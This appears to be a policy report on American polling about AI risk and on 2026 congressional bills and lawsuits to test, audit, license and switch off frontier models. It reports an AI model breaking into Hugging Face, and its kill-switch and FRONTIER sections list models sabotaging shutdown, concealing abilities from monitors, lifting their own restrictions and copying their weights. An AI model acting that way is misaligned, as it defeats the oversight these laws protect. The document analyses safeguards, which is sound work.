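In October the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, published a poll that showed a wider gap between the parties. About eight in ten adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). But about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. The two organisations funded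 their July survey and used a panel drawn from randomly sampled households, according to AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026). Such panels are generally more reliable than online polls of volunteers.

Fewer people want AI development to stop. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed with a pause on more advanced systems because AI was already advanced enough, while 31% wanted development to continue because of the benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% chose stopping until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, while 47% chose slowing down. The option to slow down probably explains part of the difference. Someone uneasy about AI may well choose a pause when the only alternative is to continue, but would prefer a slowdown if the pollster offered one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Bernie Sanders and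 Greg Casar can therefore point to a plurality for a pause in one poll, but not a majority.

Wording matters even more when a question sets safety against competition with other countries. When Ipsos asked whether it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly or to keep its lead, 73% chose safety and 23% chose the lead. A week earlier, Public First had described a case in which making AI safer meant that the United States fell behind. Only 43% found this acceptable, while 37% preferred to accept the risk and keep the lead.

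The two polls could differ without anyone having changed their mind that week. Someone answering Ipsos could choose safety and hope that the United States would stay ahead anyway, whereas Public First's question said that it would lose its lead. Which question is fairer depends on how far a law would set the country back in the AI race. If Speaker Johnson is right about the effect of a moratorium, Public First's question is the better test and the public is nearly evenly divided. Supporters of testing and audits believe their rules would set the country back little or not at all, and if they are right, they can cite the 73% who chose safety in the Ipsos poll as evidence of public support.

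Most of these polls came from news organisations and universities. Polls from campaign groups should be read with more care. Demand Progress, a progressive group that favours tighter rules, published *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), for which the Bullfinch Group polled 2,000 adults from 6 to 11 September 2025. The survey asked whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, and 63% said yes, but the question itself gave biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and blackmail as examples.

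Polls can also make the public look relaxed about AI. In a July 2026 HarrisX poll of 2,011 registered voters, 56% had a favourable view of AI and 36% an unfavourable one (Barrab, 2026, *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*). This hardly contradicts the support for regulation, because people can like a technology and still want it regulated.

### Whether the September warnings changed opinion

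None of these pollsters published results for the same question about extinction from shortly before and shortly after 8 September, so their polls cannot show that the warnings changed that belief. YouGov's comparison of liberals and conservatives covers three years, so it cannot show what changed in a single week.

Reuters and Ipsos did repeat a broader question. In September 39% said that AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since they began asking in March. If the August poll had a similar margin of error, the margin on the difference between the two is larger than either:

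√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

A 3-point rise is within that margin, so it could be chance. In September, 53% told Quinnipiac they expected AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives, about the same share as in its March poll.

The best hint of a shift comes from a poll YouGov ran for The Economist from 18 to 21 September, reported in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In the poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans said the risks of AI were very serious, though those risks could include lost jobs and hacking as well as extinction. Opinion had also been growing more negative before the summer's events. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good had risen from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. But the share had been 40% in 2023, so some of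 the apparent surge is a return to an earlier level.

Comparing one pollster's figures from before September with another's from afterwards is unreliable. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported 63% in February, and AP-NORC reported 64% in October, but these similar figures don't show that opinion stayed the same. In Pew's poll, 16% of respondents said they were not sure, while AP-NORC's three published answers add up to nearly 100%. Excluding the unsure raises Pew's figure to 75% (63 ÷ 84). YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in May, and its answers also leave no room for the unsure.

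| Pollster | Date (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure | Too fast, without the unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | none shown | 71% |
| AP-NORC, in Fortune | published 8 October | 64% | 27% | 8% | none shown | 65% |

On the adjusted figures, fewer people thought AI was moving too fast after the warnings than before them. That comparison is unreliable too, because the pollsters used different samples and wording. Even in YouGov's own polls, the share of independents who thought AI was advancing too quickly fell from 69% to 59% in three weeks, when it asked a similar question from 29 May to 1 June (YouGov, 2026). No event in those weeks obviously explains the drop.

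### Why so few people vote on it

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't list AI, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and listed AI. So roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction listed AI (2 ÷ 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). The published figures are rounded, so these rates are barely distinguishable, and expecting extinction made little or no difference to whether a voter listed AI as a top issue.

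The poll came three months before Coxon's resignation, but other subjects still dominated just before the election. On 8 October, Pew's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported that the economy was the top issue for voters in both parties. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) listed the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as the leading priorities. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reported that the share of Americans naming inflation as their top issue reached a new high in October. The day before the vote, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported an AP-NORC survey that put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI.

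One reason people can worry about extinction without naming AI as a top issue is the form of the question. They can agree with any number of statements, such as that extinction is worrying or that companies should meet safety standards. But someone asked for two top issues can name AI only by leaving out another concern, such as rent, medical bills or a war. Those problems also already exist, while extinction is a forecast.

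Another reason is that voters may not see what their vote would achieve. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the AP that he feared for his job, compared AI to the film *Terminator*, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Few people in an AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, so even worried voters had little reason to pick one candidate over another. In a Pew survey, 67% also had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*. Democrats, who are keener than Republicans on slowing AI down, were also more sceptical that the government could regulate it.

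Members of Congress have good reason to respond to the issues voters rank highly rather than those on which they merely have a preference. A senator may lose no votes by ignoring an opinion that 86% of people hold weakly, but may lose the seat by ignoring food prices. In April 2013, for example, polls found that about nine in ten Americans favoured background checks for all gun buyers, but a Senate proposal to extend the checks got 54 votes, short of the 60 it needed. Voters who opposed the checks were fewer but more likely to base their vote on the issue.

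A small group can still matter if its members care enough and live in the right places. Opposition to data centres may be the clearest example in AI, because the centres bring noise and construction to particular towns. EconoTimes reported that 72% of people in a separate poll opposed having one in their community. The risk of human extinction has no such local constituency, and most of the direct pressure on Congress over it has come from organised groups whose staff work on the issue whatever voters' priorities are.

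### The coalition letter of 16 September

Eight days after Coxon's post, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to John Thune, Chuck Schumer and the rest of the Senate, which was working on a framework for AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that signed the letter, published it (ARI, 2026). The signatories wrote that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", and cited the summer's break-ins and several whistleblowers as evidence.

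Some signatories specialized in AI risk, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and FAR.AI. But the list also included Consumer Reports, the children's media group Common Sense Media, the good-government group Common Cause, and Public Citizen, which has campaigned against corporate power since the 1970s. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, signed alongside the progressive Demand Progress Action. The individuals who signed included Alex Bores, a New York State assemblyman, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. No AI company or trade union signed. The groups worked on a wide range of subjects, but more of them came from the left than from the right, as did the calls for urgency in Congress.

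The signatories' main demand was that any federal framework let the government set mandatory, enforceable safety standards for advanced AI, instead of leaving companies to write their own. They saw the companies' recent promises of openness as progress, but thought the companies would still decide how far that openness went. They also wanted mandatory audits by independent bodies, with models evaluated both inside and outside the company before release. The audits would cover how developers build models as well as the finished product. Some of the incidents involved unreleased models, which a test at the point of sale would miss. The signatories also asked Congress to let states go further than the federal rules.

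They called these measures a minimum and said that whistleblower protection and rules on children's chatbots also deserved attention. They did not ask for a pause or a ban, although some of them wanted one. The Future of Life Institute had organised a call for a six-month pause in 2023, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Leaving out a pause or ban made sense for a coalition that included consumer and family groups. It also brought the letter close to the views of the 86% of respondents in Quinnipiac's poll who support independent standards, rather than the 30% who would stop development.

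The signatories left the hardest parts of the drafting to the Senate: which models would count as advanced, which agency would write the standards, and what should happen to a model that failed an audit. An audit that can block a release works much like a licence, whereas one that only produces a report gives the public information. A senator could therefore support everything in the letter and still disagree with the signatories about how much power the government should have. The signatories also asked people to rely on a government that two-thirds of Americans doubt can regulate AI, though they would presumably answer that the companies deserve even less trust. Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

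### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

Public Citizen went much further two months later, when it and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). A lawsuit avoids the sixty-vote threshold and the President's veto, because a single judge can order a company to stop.

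The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. The main law, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business acts, and "unfair" can cover conduct that no specific statute forbids. The plaintiffs argue, roughly, that a company acts unfairly towards the public if it knowingly exposes everyone to a danger that its own executives describe as possibly fatal. Courts can issue an injunction ordering a company to stop an unfair practice.

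Using the executives' words is clever, because the companies can't easily call their own warnings absurd. But a warning is evidence of what an executive believes about the future, and a court will also want to know what harm the companies are doing now. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must show they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The California Supreme Court made this easier for nonprofits in 2023 by ruling that an organisation can qualify if it diverts staff time and other resources to counter the practice. The plaintiffs would still have to connect that loss to the building of frontier models.

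A judge may also be reluctant to decide whether an entire industry should stop its main work. California courts can decline to issue an order under this law if it would require them to settle complex economic policy questions that belong to legislators or regulators, and the companies are likely to argue that this is such a case. An injunction would also bind only the companies in the suit, not their rivals abroad. If the case succeeds or even gets far, it could discourage executives from speaking openly about the dangers they see.

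The plaintiffs may benefit without winning, because they could demand internal documents about safety if a judge lets the case proceed. Coxon's critics complained that he had not produced such documents. Getting them would take time, and a case filed in mid-November would normally still be waiting for the companies' first formal response in early December.

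## Bills to test, audit and license the most advanced models

The coalition that wrote to the Senate on 16 September left the details of a law to legislators, who had proposed several versions by early December 2026. The mildest would make companies disclose more. The strictest would require licensing, barring companies from releasing a model until a government body approved it. Congress had passed none of them.

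Two of the main bills apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, an operation being a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that much work. With 10,000 such chips, it would take just under four months:

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 10^4) = 10^7 seconds ≈ 116 days

Before training a model, a developer can calculate how much computing power it will take, but nobody knows what the model can do until someone tests it. Computing power is therefore a convenient way to decide who must comply, though it is only a rough guide to which models are dangerous.

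### Compulsory tests at the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025, according to Captain Compliance's *Congress’s AI Evaluation Act*. Under the bill, the Secretary of Energy would set up a programme to evaluate models above the 10^26 mark. According to ObjectSecurity, a security company, the programme would include standardised tests, some of them classified, and exercises in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Staff would then write formal reports on dangers including loss of control and an adversary turning the system into a weapon.

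One reason to choose the Energy Department is that it runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons and employs many scientists cleared to handle secret information. Finding out whether a model can help with a weapon sometimes requires knowing how the weapon works.

The bill would require developers to take part in the programme's testing and supply what the department asks for. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its model and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model even if the results were alarming.

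Hawley and Blumenthal were unusually direct about extinction. According to the bill text on Congress.wiki, the department's evaluations must cover "existential threats to humanity", and its staff must draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress, based on the test results. The bill would therefore mostly gather evidence for a second law, which would have to get through the same committees and reach the same sixty-vote threshold.

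### Private auditors with a government licence

In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan chose private auditors instead. Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Trahan wrote that she came to support such a bill because of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model.

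They released the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The 269-page draft also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

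The main duties in the frontier part applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, they would have to publish a safety framework, issue a report before deploying each new model, and report accidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office. CAISI would license private "independent verification organizations" to audit the developers. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article supporting the draft, adds that these organizations would report to CAISI at least twice a year. If one found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

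On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Its five original cosponsors included Franklin and Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Capitol Releases' *What They're Saying* describes the bill as an update of the draft's Commerce Department provisions. Peters said he had supported the first draft "so we could develop a better bill", according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*.

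The bill text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts companies into three tiers, and each tier carries the duties of the one below it:

- A frontier developer is any organisation that has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations. It must publish a report on each new model, including any risk assessments, no later than the moment of release. It must also tell the government about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
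- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for an independent audit every year.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a licensed verifier.

In the annual audit, an auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework, so a company with a careless framework could pass. A verifier judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. Verifiers may see unredacted records and must report at least every six months. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence from the industry. The models themselves would not need a licence.

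These provisions concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of three things: giving more help than is publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

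The bill's strongest power lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the limits on the Secretary's power. A provisional order lasts 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary may renew it only with a new finding. The company can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington.

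*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, called the FRONTIER Act "a visibility bill at heart" with "a big stick attached", which is about right. Most violations carry a fine of up to $1 million a day, while breaching an emergency order carries a fine of up to $10 million a day and, if wilful, is a crime. A company that only just qualifies for the top tier has revenue of about $4.6 million a day ($5 billion ÷ 1,095 days). The ordinary fine could take roughly a fifth of that, and the fine for breaching an emergency order could take more than twice that, making it a much stronger deterrent. The ordinary fine would matter much less to a company several times larger.

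In August, after OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, Subramanyam sought to add language on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act and pressed for a markup in September, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. The House left for its recess without voting on the bill.

### Disclosure through the Federal Trade Commission

On 24 September, Democratic senators Chris Coons of Delaware and Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Republican senators Katie Britt of Alabama and James Lankford of Oklahoma released a milder bill, focused on transparency. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026).

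The FTC already polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so Congress would not need to create an agency to enforce a disclosure law. The FTC can act against a company that misleads its customers about safety, but acting against a company that says nothing is much harder. A disclosure law would prevent companies from staying silent. It would also be the easiest of these proposals for a sceptical senator to accept, because officials would not decide which models the public may use.

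### Stricter bills after the election

By the first week of December, a month after Democrats won control of the next Congress, there were three stricter proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compared them. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

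Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah wrote the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. They published an outline on 19 November, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, and developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed outsiders.

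The SAFE draft also covers how fast AI develops. CAISI could make companies set and keep to limits on the growth of their models' capabilities or on what goes into developing them. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, the process that worried Evan Hubinger most.

Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate. He had written in September that he had been hearing about the "existential threat to humankind for years", and he wanted a law putting independent monitors inside every AI company (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). His bill would create full licensing, with checks by independent verifiers. Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed much the same in 2023. Their framework, published by the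 Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal, would have granted licences only to companies with programmes for risk management, pre-release testing and incident reporting. They dropped licensing from the bill they introduced two years later, presumably because it had attracted so little support.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills. It keeps the independent verifiers and lets the government block dangerous models, but contains no binding federal safety standards. Trahan said she was still talking to Obernolte, who had not formally joined the new version. That left Maloy as the only Republican backing any of the three bills. Three Republicans had backed the June draft, and the bills had become stronger as that support shrank.

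| Bill | Sponsors | Covers | Who checks | What the government could do | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Models above 10^26 operations | Energy Department | Bar deployment by developers that do not take part; at least $1 million a day | Introduced September 2025; sponsors sought a vote in September 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Mainly developers with over $500 million in revenue | Licensed private verifiers | Ask a court to block deployment | Discussion draft, June 2026; partly carried into the FRONTIER Act |
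| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte (R), Franklin (R), Trahan (D) and others | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Auditors and, for the top tier, licensed verifiers | Issue emergency orders; up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for breaching an order | Introduced July 2026 |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Trahan (D) | Frontier models | Independent verifiers | Block dangerous models, without binding safety standards | Released by early December 2026 |
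| FTC disclosure bill | Coons (D), Schatz (D), Britt (R), Lankford (R) | Certain AI companies | FTC | Enforce disclosure | Released September 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Frontier models | Government evaluators inside companies | Set standards, block release, issue emergency orders, impose civil penalties | Discussion draft by early December 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Advanced models | Independent verifiers | Refuse the approval that a release requires | Introduced by early December 2026 |

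### One dangerous model under each bill

Suppose a very large developer has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and plans to release it next month. Tests show that the model can give someone with modest training instructions for making a biological weapon, including advice that is not publicly available. The company still wants to release it, and the bill is fully in force.

Under S. 2938, the Energy Department would probably discover the danger, because the developer must submit the model for evaluation. But the department could stop the release only if the developer refused to take part or withheld something it had to provide. A developer that cooperated could release the model the next day, although officials might shame it into waiting and few companies would want to explain such a release to Congress. The FTC bill would be weaker still, because honestly disclosing the result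 would satisfy a duty to disclose.

Under the Great American AI Act, the verifier could report that the model was too dangerous, but the release would stop only if an attorney general chose to sue and a judge agreed.

Under the original FRONTIER Act, the verifier would probably find the company's safeguards inadequate and recommend changes, such as filters that block questions about pathogens. The company would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier another seven to say whether that was enough. The verifier would send a negative opinion to the government, but this would not by itself block the release. If the verifier decided that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, however, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then forbid the release for 45 days under a provisional order and for 90 more under a final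 one. Extending the ban beyond those 135 days would require a new finding.

The bill defines an "imminent" risk as one that is "present or impending", and a model with these abilities presents the risk as soon as people can use it. The company would therefore have a weak argument if it objected that nobody is about to attack anyone, though a court could disagree. The Secretary could also decline to act, because the bill uses "may" throughout.

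The same model could more easily escape scrutiny if it came from a smaller company, because developers below the top tier have no licensed verifier. A frightening test result also does not count as a critical safety incident, a term that covers tampering with or theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), actual harm, loss of control, and certain kinds of deception by the model. The developer could therefore publish its risk report on the day of release, and the Secretary might learn of the danger only then. If the company had posted the weights online, an order could not retrieve the copies.

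SAFE and MONITOR are the most likely to stop the release. Under SAFE, government evaluators would test the model before even the company's own staff could use it, and the Secretary could block it. Under MONITOR, the company could not release the model without approval. MONITOR differs most from FRONTIER when officials are slow, divided or short of staff, because under either version of FRONTIER the model goes on sale unless someone stops it. Supporters of licensing see the wait for approval as its main advantage, while opponents see it as the main drawback because every harmless model would have to wait too.

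### Misuse and loss of control

A power to block releases deals fairly well with misuse, such as making a biological weapon, because misuse usually requires people outside the company to have access to the model. It leaves much of the extinction risk unaddressed, because a company could lose control of a model that only its own staff use, for example one that is helping to build its successor. The September warnings described roughly this scenario.

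The testing and auditing bills all cover more than misuse, which was the main focus of the 2024 proposal by Mitt Romney and his colleagues. The FTC bill would not directly prevent either danger, though disclosure might expose both.

Of these bills, S. 2938 addresses loss of control most openly, but it only calls for studying the risk. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that the sponsors consider the attention to extreme scenarios a strength of the bill. That is a reasonable defence of the testing, since nobody can prepare for a failure without looking for it. The complaint remains that the department could find such a failure and have no power to act on it.

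The two bills by Obernolte and Trahan differ in how they treat deception by AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft left out a type of incident included in state laws, in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. The FRONTIER Act restored it, except where a test was designed to provoke the deception. Verifiers must also assess risks from a company's internal use of its models, and emergency orders can cover internal use and development. The original FRONTIER Act is therefore stronger on loss of control than its reputation as a transparency bill suggests.

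Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the summer's intrusion into Hugging Face within 72 hours as a loss of control. But the intrusion killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so the Secretary could have suspended the model only by finding that it was likely to cause much greater harm.

MONITOR's approval requirement applies to release, so it is better suited to preventing misuse. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the first bill to deal directly with self-improvement, because it would let officials limit the pace of development and require human oversight. If Hubinger is right about where the danger lies, SAFE is the only one of these bills that would give officials a routine way to intervene before a company has built the dangerous system. The others would mostly have officials study the danger, hear about it or respond to it.

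### Objections and the sponsors' replies

Businesses and many Republicans worry about cost, especially for small companies. Franklin replied that the FRONTIER Act applies only to "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, and spares start-ups from "unnecessary federal red tape". The cost of training such models mostly supports his claim. Training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 28 million chip-hours on the chips described earlier. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs at least $56 million, and more in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

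Franklin's argument has one possible gap. The definition of a frontier model counts the computing used for later modifications as well as for the original training, so someone could read it to cover a small company that makes modest changes to a large model it downloaded for free. The company's duties would be light, mainly filing a report on each model and reporting incidents, but Congress could easily make the exemption explicit.

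Critics also have good reason to complain that thresholds go out of date. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 4 × 10^26 operations today would take 5 × 10^25 in three years, which would put it outside the law without making it any safer. The original FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to consider such advances when reviewing the thresholds every two years, but allows only increases. That protects small companies from a regulator who wants to expand, but it also prevents officials from lowering the thresholds, which better algorithms are likely to make necessary. Jacobs said that SAFE "is built to adapt as the technology changes", and its sponsors will need to make sure officials can lower a threshold as well as raise it.

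Several definitions are also weak. "Loss of control" counts as a critical safety incident under the original FRONTIER Act, but the bill's list of definitions does not explain the phrase. A verifier must judge whether a company has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. That test is close to unusable for extinction risk, because competent verifiers could study the same model and reach opposite conclusions. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, Hubinger's 10% amounts to 800 million, and a verifier who thinks extinction impossible would enter zero.

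Supporters value this flexibility. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, argues that licensed verifiers can keep up with the technology better than technical standards written into a statute. He is probably right about technical details such as which tests to run, but how much risk the public should bear is a different kind of decision, and the bill leaves much of it to private firms. The coalition that wrote to the Senate wanted the government to set the standards. SAFE would do so, but neither version of FRONTIER fully does. The original version lets the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks, but these requirements are not limits on what a model may do.

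Checking the most advanced models will require scarce and expensive expertise. The policy framework annotated in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) predicts that self-improving AI will create challenges that "existing institutions are not equipped to address". The opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that Congress should not simply pay CAISI to run the tests because "the tests don't exist yet". Licensing several verifiers would let them compete to invent better ones. But under the FRONTIER Act the company being checked hires its own verifier, and a verifier that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The bill addresses some of this with rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly report to Congress on the verifiers' independence. It also makes verifiers immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where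 someone proves wilful misconduct. Few firms would take the work without that protection, but it leaves losing the licence as the main penalty for a bad assessment.

SAFE avoids that conflict by using government evaluators, but the government would have to recruit people whom AI companies can pay far more. Maloy, its Republican sponsor, said the aim was to bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work.

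Delay may be the hardest objection to answer. Hashim and colleagues call it SAFE's biggest problem, because most measures would wait 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. The original FRONTIER Act is no faster, since the rules for licensing verifiers would be due 180 days after enactment and companies would then have a year from the first licence to hire one. If Congress passed either bill in June 2027, routine checks of the largest developers would begin around December 2028. Beyer said Congress should move "swiftly" and also "get it right", and agencies need time to write rules that survive in court. But if the danger arrives as soon as Samuel Marks fears, the emergency orders could be the only part of the law in force by then.

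## Proposals for off switches, pauses and a ban on superintelligence

An emergency order works only if the company can carry it out, but no federal law requires AI companies to be able to switch off their models. A bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran would require this. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to stop companies much earlier, by pausing work on advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence.

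### What the kill switch is

Lieu and Moran introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The bill would require a company to keep the ability to stop a model's inference (the running of a trained model to produce answers or actions), cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down completely. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days. The department would also consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup. Backups matter because officials may hesitate to switch off a model that helps run a power grid.

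A system needs a switch if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. At $2 per chip-hour, on the chips described in the previous section, $100 million buys:

50 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 ≈ 1.8 × 10^26 operations

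That is slightly above the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million will buy more operations, so larger models will fall outside the rule, but the department could correct for this in its yearly updates to the definitions.

Solender described the switch as "human-activated", and the humans would be the company's own staff. Officials would have no button to press. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but only after finding that one of these incidents had occurred:

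- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- People lose control of the system, meaning that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include lifting its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

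Lieu and Moran define loss of control, which the original FRONTIER Act does not, and set much lower thresholds for deaths and damage. Three of the four types of incident require no injury, so officials could act before anyone was hurt.

After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn its users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check compliance through an audit, an inspection or data from the system. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations, including having no working switch, and $20 million a day for defying an order.

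The bill is weak on preparation for an emergency. Officials could investigate a company and demand documents, and they might write tests into the rules, but the bill does not require a company to demonstrate its off switch until someone orders the company to use it. A company could first discover that its switch doesn't work during an emergency. Requiring regular drills would be a simple amendment.

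### Copies, resistance and late discovery

The developer of a popular model can stop all of its copies, even when thousands are running in many data centres, because it owns or rents the machines. An off switch works best for "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu said that these models were already hacking other companies.

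An off switch cannot stop a copy that the developer does not control. Thieves might steal the weights, a company might publish them, or a model might copy itself to someone else's computers. Stopping the model would then require finding every machine running it. The bill applies to companies that sell access to a model, so a company that only publishes weights might not need a switch. However, the department must consider how developers release weights when it updates the definitions.

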